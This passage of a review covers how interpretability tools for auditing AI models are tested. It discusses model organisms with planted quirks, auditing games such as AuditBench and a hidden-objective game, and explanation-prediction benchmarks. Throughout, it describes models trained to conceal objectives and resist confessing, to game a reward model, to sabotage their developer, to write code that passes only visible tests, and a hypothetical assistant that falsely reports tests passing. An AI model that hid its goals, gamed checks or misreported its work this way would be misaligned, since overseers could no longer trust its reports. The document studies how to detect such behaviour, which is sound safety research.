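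A fault that arises during ordinary training is less likely to leave such a trace, because the data cover many subjects. The researchers found few or no traces of broad chat training. The narrow trace remained readable when they compared organisms with the model as it was before chat training, even though δ then included the effects of both chat and narrow training.

Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the trace. Even one ordinary passage for every ten documents made a significant difference, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator mostly failed. However, the organisms also expressed the false facts less consistently, so in some cases there may have been less to find.

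Some model organisms reveal their training data without any white-box tool. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined the smaller AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents. These models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although no prompt had told them they were PRISM-4. One continued "Imagine a world" with a passage about PRISM-4's opaque answers. Arcadia Alignment also found garbled reasoning in these models. A member of the AuditBench team replied that the team had trained the models without reasoning and had used a larger set for its main results. Training without reasoning probably explains the garbled reasoning, but not the mentions of PRISM-4 and its maker.

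### Sixty-one organisms with three quirks

One organism may be easier to read than another because it shows its behaviour more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to rule this out by making organisms that show the same quirk about equally often but learned it in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

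They planted each quirk in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. Six of these train a finished model further on preference pairs, demonstrations or synthetic documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh, integrated training, puts the quirk into the model's original preference training, where the altered pairs make up less than 2.5% of the data. This was possible for OLMo because its developers publish their training data. Gemma's developers do not, so the researchers gave Gemma an added round of OLMo's preference training with the quirk included.

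The researchers made 42 organisms, one for each combination of three quirks, two models and seven methods. They added 14 by repeating the OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, and 5 by training submarine organisms on newly generated data, for a total of 61. They then produced 96 distilled variants, using OLMo models as teachers for Gemma students and Gemma models as teachers for OLMo students.

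To match the organisms, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until a similar share of answers showed the quirk on prompts that should trigger it. In the OLMo organisms, the shares were 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines, compared with 3%, 3% and 21% before training. Nearly all organisms were within six percentage points of the integrated version of the same quirk. On unrelated prompts, the organisms in the main results showed the quirk at most 1% of the time. A language model that read their ordinary answers could rarely guess the quirk. The exceptions were the OLMo submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left these and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

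The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. They applied each one to the difference between an organism's activations and those of the model it came from. For the oracles and steering, one language model guessed the quirk from the tool's output and another graded the guess. For the two lenses, a judge who already knew the quirk picked out the relevant tokens, which is an easier test. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but only one of 12 organisms gave a result above the noise on their main measure.

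Detection varied widely between organisms with the same quirk. These are the logit lens results for submarines in OLMo, where the last column gives the average probability that the lens assigned to relevant tokens at the final layer:

| Training method | Answers showing the quirk | Probability of relevant tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
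| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The integrated organism mentioned submarines most often, but its quirk was about 20 times harder to read than that of the organism trained on demonstrations alone. The ranking also depends on the layer. One layer earlier, the demonstrations-only organism had the lowest score of the five, at 0.003. The result of testing a single organism at a single layer would therefore depend heavily on which organism and layer were chosen.

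Integrated organisms had essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores for every quirk in both models when tested with activation oracles and steering. The same was true with the logit lens, except for the Italian food quirk. Integrated training is closer to how a quirk might arise in a real product, so the usual organisms may make these tools look better than they are.

Distillation generally made quirks even harder to read. Oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the trained organisms and 16.3% for their students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of teachers trained on preference pairs, compared with 28.9% for students of teachers trained on demonstrations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers and so doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data. Students of teachers that had only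 been told to show the quirk were easier to read, but some of these students also showed it in the wrong places.

Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect on the oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This seems to conflict with the results of Minder and colleagues, but they kept the amount of quirk data fixed and let the quirk weaken. Szablewski and colleagues had to change the amount of training to keep the quirk equally strong. For example, the OLMo cake organism trained on preference pairs needed 13,504 examples with mixing and 2,688 without. Their ordinary data also contained many duplicates, which may have made the mixing less effective.

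Submarine organisms trained on newly generated quirk data were generally harder to read than the originals. The order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for cakes, which were hard to read in most versions anyway. Some rankings of the training methods changed between OLMo and Gemma.

The two original models have only about a billion parameters each, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. Larger models might store a quirk differently, and the tools might also work better on them. Organisms matched on how often a quirk appears may still differ in other ways, such as which prompts trigger it. Still, the study is strong evidence that a tool's score on one organism is a poor predictor of its score on another, even when both have the same quirk.

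### Criteria for a realistic organism

If the training method matters so much, researchers need some way to tell good organisms from bad ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing each organism with its original model on three criteria:

- The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not when someone removes the trigger.
- The organism should keep its general abilities, which they measure with a general-knowledge exam, a test of chat quality and, where relevant, questions from a specialist field.
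- Its outputs should look natural. A classifier should be unable to tell its written reasoning from the original's, and the method of Minder and colleagues should find few tokens related to the training.

A review of 11 earlier projects found that all had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported chat quality, which can directly affect an audit. In one existing set, each model had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, from training that rewarded only a "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons. An investigator who gets no explanation from such a model might conclude that its behaviour is well hidden, when training has actually damaged its ability to talk. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with preference pairs, which restored much of their chat quality and made their reasoning look more natural.

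They also planted three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in an 8-billion-parameter model that answers medical questions. They make three recommendations from these experiments. The first is to use preference pairs instead of demonstrations, because organisms trained on pairs kept more of their medical knowledge. They also advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, since in all six comparisons it made the organism's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, for example by adding more bulleted lists. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated data to remove certain traces, but these medical organisms barely had them.

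The last recommendation is to merge the organism with its original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The model is the organism at q = 1 and the original at q = 0. For one organism with a bias about patients' age, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before and brought the model closer to the original in other ways. At 0.6, the bias fell below the minimum the researchers had set.

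Merging makes the model behave more naturally, but the bias still didn't arise naturally. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes these two kinds of realism: whether a plausible training process would produce the behaviour, and whether the model otherwise behaves like one a developer might release. The criteria of Wang, Bau and Wallace mostly measure the second.

More realistic organisms aren't always harder to read, either. When they examined 19 organisms from the Lottery study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In their own medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed less about a gender bias in organisms with better chat quality, but more about a racial bias in organisms with better medical knowledge. They caution that these links are correlational. Whatever preserved a model's knowledge may also have changed how it stored the bias. They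 also warn that people could optimise for the criteria without making organisms more realistic.

### From a planted behaviour to a natural one

Suppose an activation oracle reads the developer's dishonest copy of the older assistant and correctly says that it reports tests it didn't run. The developer would like to conclude that the oracle would find the same fault in Alder if it were there. That conclusion needs four premises:

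1. The oracle detected the behaviour, not a by-product of the training that planted it.
2. It would still have detected the behaviour if the developer had planted it differently.
3. A fault that arises naturally is at least as easy to read as the planted one.
4. The developer planted the right kind of fault.

To test whether the oracle detected the hidden behaviour, the developer can train another copy of the assistant as a control. Its training conversations would also be about test reports, with the same length and style, but every report would be true. If the oracle also describes the control as dishonest, it is probably responding to the subject of the training, much as the money probe responded to money. Most published tests of model organisms don't include such a control, and the results on narrow training suggest that many would need one.

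The developer must also run the oracle under the conditions of a real audit. Most of the successes in the Lottery study relied on comparing the organism with a version that didn't have the quirk. Alder may have no such version, especially if the fault arose early in training. Without the comparison, the best logit lens result for submarines fell from 0.69 to about 0.00001.

The Lottery study gives good reason to doubt that success carries over to other ways of planting the same fault. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on organisms made by many methods, including distillation, and giving no weight to a single result. If the oracle finds false reports in all of them, the premise becomes much more plausible. If it finds them only in models trained on demonstrations, the developer has shown only that it works on that kind of model.

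The hardest premise to support is that a natural fault is as easy to read as a planted one. One strategy is to make model organisms so difficult that success on them would carry over to easier natural cases. Ward (2026), in *Three Types of Model Organism*, calls these worst-case organisms and counts AuditBench among them. They differ from natural organisms, whose faults emerge from a realistic training process, and from constructed ones, which researchers give the feared property directly so they can study it. But training a model not to confess makes its fault harder to find by questioning the model, and may do little to make its activations harder to read. If the training leaves an obvious trace in the model, the organism can't serve as a worst case for a white-box tool.

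*On Model Organisms* (2026) compares models with planted behaviours to mouse strains that develop something like a human disease, and points out that the mouse and human diseases may share little except their symptoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), medical researchers often choose animals for their symptoms even when they don't know the cause. Such animals can be enough for testing a treatment that acts on the symptoms. But an interpretability tool is supposed to identify the internal cause, which is where a planted fault and a natural one are most likely to differ.

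Biologists can partly justify applying results from mice to humans by common ancestry and shared mechanisms. Alder's developer can argue similarly if the organism is a close relative of Alder. Minder and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, so planted and natural dishonesty might both draw on what the original model had learned about lying. This is plausible, but the Lottery organisms were close relatives too, and their quirks still differed greatly in how easy they were to read. The direct test is to try the tool on faults that nobody planted, but researchers then have to establish the right answer another way.

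The last premise limits the conclusion even if the others hold, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. A commenter on Ward's post wrote that model organisms can show that a kind of failure exists, but never that it doesn't. Finding planted false reports would give the developer reason to trust the oracle only about false reports.

A failure on an organism can be more informative. If the oracle misses false reports in a model that gives them constantly, even with an honest version available for comparison, the developer has little reason to rely on the oracle for Alder. Before rejecting it, the developer should check that the organism can still hold a normal conversation, because heavy fine-tuning may have changed the organism's activations too much for the oracle to read.

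## Auditing games that test a tool in an investigator's hands

Alder's developer already knew the answer when trying an activation oracle on the dishonest copy of the older assistant. Someone who knows that a model fakes its test results will pick the word "tests" out of a page of output, while a reviewer who doesn't know might follow up twenty other words first. An auditing game removes this advantage. One group plants a fault in a model, and an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is tries to find it with the tool.

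### Players and rules

A researcher proposed the auditing game for language models in 2021, in a post on an AI alignment forum. An attacker alters a model so that it breaks some specification. An auditor, who gets only the altered model, has to describe the flaw, and a judge who knows what the attacker did decides whether the description is right. The main argument for the game was that it tests the worst case, because the auditor has to find what the attacker hid and can't just report whatever they manage to understand, as researchers can when they explore a model freely.

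A reader of the post asked what would happen if the auditor found a flaw that the attacker had not introduced, since every language model has many. Later games have not solved this problem. The 56 models in AuditBench still have whatever quirks their original model had, so an investigator can report a real flaw and get no credit for it, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

A forum post from 2022 adapted the game to claims about a model's internals, such as whether a model is searching for the best move. A red team sets the test and a blue team tries to pass it with its own tool. If one model plays chess well and the other plays random legal moves, the blue team could tell them apart by watching them play, so a judge has to check that it used the tool. Whenever the blue team succeeds, the red team designs a harder test. The post also described a circular problem. To be sure that a model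 has some internal property, the red team needs a tool that detects the property, but the game is supposed to test that tool. Later games mostly avoid this problem by planting behaviours, which the people who planted them can confirm from the model's outputs.

Investigators must not know the answer in advance, because a hidden fault is much easier to recognise than to guess. Human investigators can therefore play a given game only once. Researchers now often use AI agents instead, which can be restarted repeatedly from the same state. But an agent's training data may describe the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the published game they were reusing. A published game will probably become less useful as newer models are trained on descriptions of it.

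The definition of a win also matters. In AuditBench, the investigator submits ten predictions and wins if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Wrong predictions are not penalised, which is reasonable for a tool that only has to suggest hypotheses. A tool whose findings could block a release needs a game that penalises false accusations, which requires including models with nothing planted in them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a game. A human working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and two benign models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would flag a benign model.

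### Uplift over a strong baseline

Suppose 20 investigators examine the dishonest copy of the older assistant with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and 12 of them find the false reports. If 11 out of 20 other investigators find them just by chatting with the model, the NLA has contributed very little. Researchers therefore report uplift:

uplift = share of games won with the tool − share won without it

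Here the difference is 5 percentage points (60% − 55%), or one game. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, uses the same measure.

Uplift depends heavily on what investigators can do without the tool. One AuditBench model gives sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever someone asks about specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with one version of this model found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it succeeded in 8, an uplift of 44 percentage points. But an agent with a good black-box tool succeeded in 15, so the agent with the SAE did 44 points worse than that one.

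For a developer, the relevant comparison is with strong black-box methods, which are always available and usually cheaper. Ideally, one group of investigators would get the best black-box tools and another would get the same tools plus the white-box one. Most of the results below come from a simpler design, in which each investigator gets one tool in addition to ordinary conversation with the model. That design can show which tool is best alone, but a tool that does worse alone may still find faults that the best one misses.

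### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game with human teams in 2025. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please its reward model, which scores answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the target, the planters first trained it on text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, which range from harmless ones, like a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, like an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The planters then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

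Investigators could easily notice the chocolate, but to win they had to work out why the model behaved strangely in many unrelated ways. Three of the four blinded teams detected the hidden objective.

The result is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but weaker evidence about any particular tool, because so much depended on the training data. Someone who searches that data for "reward model" may find the invented documents and read the answer there. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the interpretability tools that helped in the company's earlier experiments did so by leading investigators back to the data.

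*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with AI agents that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked essentially as a complicated search engine for incriminating data.

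Using training data is fair, since Alder's developer has Alder's data and ought to search it. But the planted documents were unusually convenient because they stated the motive outright. If Alder learned to give false reports because a grader happened to reward them, there may be no document that describes this. A tool that succeeded in the 2025 game by locating a document could then find nothing.

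### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent on all 56 AuditBench models, because testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. The 14 planted behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, which cover every combination of two training methods (documents or demonstrations) and two strengths of training against confessing.

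The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts at each target model in each configuration, or 896 attempts per configuration, and each attempt lasted until it had written 25,000 tokens.

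Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a plain passage with no chat format. A model that has learned not to output a secret as the assistant may output it in these other roles. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them on the target and returned the results.

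| Additional tool | Attempts won |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the planters had trained the target:

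| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessions | Effect of white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also shown as bad examples | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Confessions also shown as bad examples | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models, where agents won 51.3% of the time, averaged across all tools. In the hardest group (the last row), the average was 22.2%. Of the 12 tools, white-box or not, 9 did worse than plain conversation in that group, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

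The gain from 40.2% to 46.9% is an average over five tools with very different effects. Honesty steering lowered success by 11 points even in this group, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering, which pushes the target towards confessing, did best. But the group contains only 14 models, one per behaviour, so a single behaviour can change a tool's average substantially. With an activation oracle, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts, up from 1. That alone adds 13/16 ÷ 14, or nearly 6 points, to the oracle's average for the group.

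The comparison also favoured the scaffolded tools because they ran many new prompts on the target, and the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to look for. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. Scaffolded user sampling did, in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another, because the target wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic. An SAE that read activations from those messages might have helped too.

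Scaffolded text completion had an advantage on the models trained on documents, because they had learned their behaviour from plain text and could easily continue similar text. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group. Alder's false reports would probably not come from training on documents that describe them, so the developer should expect a lower success rate.

### When a tool finds the evidence and the agent still loses

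Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an investigator. They ran it on a target and asked a language model whether the output contained information that would identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that passed this test gave the agent little or no help. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the attempts where agents had plain text completion, they never tried it. With prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

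Other tools distract the agent. Honesty steering often makes a model admit to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then spends its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target only about a third as many probes as the default agent. Half of these agents used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. They found the model that is overprotective of animals in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 for the default agent. But they found the model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 attempts, compared with 17 for the default agent. Petri's average of 30.9% doesn't show this difference, and an investigator who knew what Petri is good at might do better than either agent.

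Finally, an agent can see the evidence and not know what it means. One model writes code that passes only the tests it can see. The SAE picked out features about the format of programming-competition problems, a strong clue for anyone who knows the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In the test without an investigator, someone who already knows the behaviour judges whether the tool's output fits it, so they have the hindsight that blinding removes. Developers who judge a tool by reading its output on a known case will tend to overrate it for the same reason. But a tool that does well on this test and badly in the game may still be useful with better filtering or a better investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the outputs of their SAE and activation oracle in several stages before the agent could use them. They developed the tools on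 12 models from the two groups with weaker training against confessions, so the tools may suit those groups better than the other two.

Uplift also varies with the fault when the investigator, tools and original model stay the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran a similar game on 163 versions of their biased medical models. The investigator had 15 turns, and consulting an interpretability tool used two, so a tool helped only if it was more useful than the questions it replaced. Honesty steering, an SAE and the Jacobian lens all helped on the models with a racial bias. On those with an age bias, honesty steering lowered the investigator's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Investigators without white-box tools did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79), where a white-box tool has less to add.

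### Pando and models that explain themselves

A white-box tool should be most valuable when a model's own explanations are missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled directly whether they were. It fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, each to make one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, choose a film, or break a safety policy. Each copy sees ten named facts about a case and follows its own hidden decision tree, which uses one to four of them. For example, a copy might buy a car only if the car is red and has more than 200 horsepower.

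A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation, such as "yes, because the brand is Ford", based on facts that don't affect the decision. The rest learned to answer without explaining.

The investigator saw ten random cases with the target model's decision on each and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same ten cases. One language model wrote a rule based on this evidence, and another used the rule to predict the target's decisions on 90 further cases. Every tool therefore worked from the same prompts, unlike in AuditBench. The investigator couldn't choose its own cases, so the game tests its ability to interpret evidence but not to search for it.

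Zhong and colleagues express the reason for this design as an inequality. If an ideal investigator makes the best possible use of everything it sees, then

accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(½ I)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the ten cases, the model's explanation and the new case already give. If a truthful explanation has revealed the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help an ideal investigator. A tool may still help real investigators by pointing out something they overlooked in the evidence they already had, but that wouldn't show that it had revealed anything hidden.

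These are the average accuracies for a selection of methods:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Truthful | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
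| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it answered truthfully and slightly hurt results when it didn't. Only the two gradient methods, plain gradients and relevance patching, helped in all three conditions. Plain gradients work as they do in saliency maps, but are applied to facts instead of pixels, and relevance patching refines the same idea. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

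The averages understate how well relevance patching identified the relevant facts, because the investigator also had to work out exact thresholds. The researchers scored the list of facts in each written rule with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong facts. Without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. But when the rule used four facts, every method predicted only 57–61% of decisions correctly, while always guessing the model's more common answer could score up to 60%.

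To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at how strongly each one highlighted each fact in the car-buying models. With relevance patching, whether the fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in the scores. With the logit lens, it explained 2%, while which fact was being scored explained 47%. The logit lens showed that the car's colour was in the input, whether or not colour affected the decision. The "deception" feature in Alder could fail in the same way.

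Even the gradient results look less impressive next to a better black-box baseline. One comparison method, which used no language model and no internals, generated decision trees that fitted the ten cases and let them vote on each new one. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false ones, close to relevance patching in both conditions. The method had an unfair advantage, because it was built on the fact that every rule was a decision tree. But its scores suggest that a good guess about the kind of rule to expect could have provided much of what the white-box tool contributed.

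The test itself may have caused some of the failures. The researchers used SAEs already trained on the original Gemma model and didn't retrain them for the altered copies. The copies, which include the 80 car-buying models that Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained, may also have been damaged. When Wang, Bau and Wallace reran nine tools, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the original results may underrate it. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The best of its 78 variants was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, so it is less likely that poor prompts were limiting the tools.

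### Reading the hidden objective with an NLA

In 2026, AI agents using an NLA sometimes won the hidden-objective game without the training data, which no earlier tool had reliably enabled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent the 2025 target to investigate and varied the agent's tools. They trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text without any of the invented documents. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA and no access to the training data identified the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA did so in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

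In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate and ran the NLA over the answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It didn't reliably help in any configuration. The NLA didn't help agents find significantly more quirks, but it helped by suggesting what the quirks had in common, which the game rewarded agents for identifying.

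The NLA also raised win rates for agents that could search all of the training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than the agents with all of the data, which tended to attribute the fault to the later stages and search there. Limiting the search to the right stage, in effect a simple hint about where to look, therefore helped more than the NLA did.

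The choice of layer makes the headline result harder to generalise. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on this target had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular quirks but never the reward model. Someone auditing Alder wouldn't know which layer to choose. They could train NLAs on several layers, but this is expensive, and each additional NLA produces more false leads.

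The researchers also changed the grading. A report won if it established that the target knew about its biases as a documented phenomenon. The grader from the 2025 replay gave too little credit to reports that established this from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct that. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until the automated grader agreed with them, and then used that grader unchanged on every run. The correction is reasonable, since an agent without the training data can't cite it, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA produces. Graders from outside the team who didn't know which tools each agent had used would make the comparison more convincing.

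It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so it had learned the story about Oxford before it read any activations, and some of its descriptions named the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the target had already learned. An NLA that tended to mention reward models whatever the activations would also win the game. The mentions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where earlier researchers had often seen reward-model features, and they disappeared at the later layer, which suggests that this NLA was responding to activations. A direct control would be to give the same NLA activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, the investigator would have learned that the target had been trained on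 text about such biases, but not that they were the reason for the chocolate.

Finally, a win rate of 12% to 15% means that more than five in six investigations failed. Running more of them helps. If each attempt has a 13% chance and the attempts are independent, then

probability that at least one of ten succeeds = 1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%

but someone still has to recognise the right report among nine or so wrong ones. A developer who only wants ideas about Alder can check all ten. One who wants to cite a single failed investigation as evidence that Alder has no hidden objective has almost nothing.

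### The investigator's skill

A common objection to auditing games is that a win may depend more on the investigator than on the tool. Bricken and colleagues' agents won the 2025 game 13% of the time when they worked alone, and often lost because they fixed on an early idea. With the same interpretability tools, the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

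Measuring uplift answers part of this objection. If the same agent plays hundreds of times with the tool and hundreds of times without it, its general skill affects both win rates. This is an advantage over games with four human teams, where one talented person could decide the outcome. But the uplift may be different for another investigator. A weak investigator may be unable to use a tool that helps an expert, or may benefit from one that an expert doesn't need. Bricken and colleagues add that their agents sometimes struggle in ways people don't, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so results with agents may not carry over to human auditors.

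AuditBench's investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. It is harder to predict whether white-box tools would help such agents more, because a better agent would interpret noisy output more skillfully but would also succeed more often without it. A developer can find out by repeating the game with investigators of different ability, including the people or agents who will review the model.

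It also helps to score the tool's output separately from the investigator's success, as AuditBench and Pando do. If the output contains the answer and the investigator still loses, the developer should work on the investigator or on how the tool presents its results. If the investigator wins but the output contained nothing relevant, the developer should not credit the tool.

### The planter's imagination

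Like every test on model organisms, a game can include only faults that somebody thought of. Games have the further problem that an investigator can learn how the people who plant the faults think. The voting trees in Pando did well because they relied on information about the sort of rule the planters used. Tool builders can benefit in the same way. Bricken and colleagues developed their agents on the same hidden-objective game they used to test them, and warn that the results may be unrepresentative despite their precautions. The choice of layer for the NLA also drew on knowledge of the same target.

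Separating the roles reduces this problem. For Alder, one team could plant faults in copies of the older assistant while another prepares the tools, with no contact between them until the tools are final. The planters should vary the training method as well as the fault, and leave some copies unmodified. After each round they could adapt the faults to whatever worked, as the 2022 proposal recommended. Existing games have done little of this. AuditBench's planters trained their models to resist questioning but not SAEs or activation oracles, and the white-box tools still did worse than better questioning.

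None of this would produce a fault that nobody had imagined. If an investigator happened to find one, the grader would have no description to compare it with. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. The developer could still reasonably prefer a tool that does well in varied games to one that does poorly.

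## Tests on behaviour and beliefs that nobody planted

Nobody planted the false test reports in Alder, so they would make a more realistic test of an interpretability tool than anything in an auditing game. But nobody knows the correct explanation for them either. Suppose that when Alder writes "all tests passed", an NLA describes a grader, while the strongest SAE feature is labelled "time pressure". The developer has no answer key to show which is right, or whether both are wrong.

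Researchers know the answer only in artificial cases, where they wrote the program or planted the behaviour themselves. Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, called this the ground truth problem in the title of a post.

Prediction and manipulation partly solve the problem, because neither requires anyone to know in advance what is going on inside the model. A good explanation of Alder's false reports should help someone predict which changes to a prompt will stop them, and the developer can check by making those changes. If a tool is supposed to read a belief, a researcher can create conditions that ought to strengthen or weaken the belief and see whether the reading changes accordingly.

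### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* introduced a prediction test in August 2026 called CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and works out what causes it. For the main evaluation, the researchers took 4,714 prompts, mostly from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a model answer each 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out behaviour that seemed unexpected and occurred at least 30% of the time. An agent then tried about 10 to 15 edits to each prompt. After each edit, it collected 30 new answers, and another model counted how many still showed the behaviour.

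In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the code multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma put it between 2 and 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

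The agent's other edits helped to rule out rival explanations:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Name the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Name them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Name them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

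Gemma made the mistake just as often without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script isn't the cause. Names that suggest the ends of a range seem to override the arithmetic, and the effect is stronger when the names suggest those ends more clearly.

The researchers use only the measured effects as ground truth, not the agent's written explanations, which may be partly wrong or leave out a cause. Each investigation yields up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and as false if it is at most 15, and drop the rest. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit the agent thought worth trying.

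### Tools that gave no uplift

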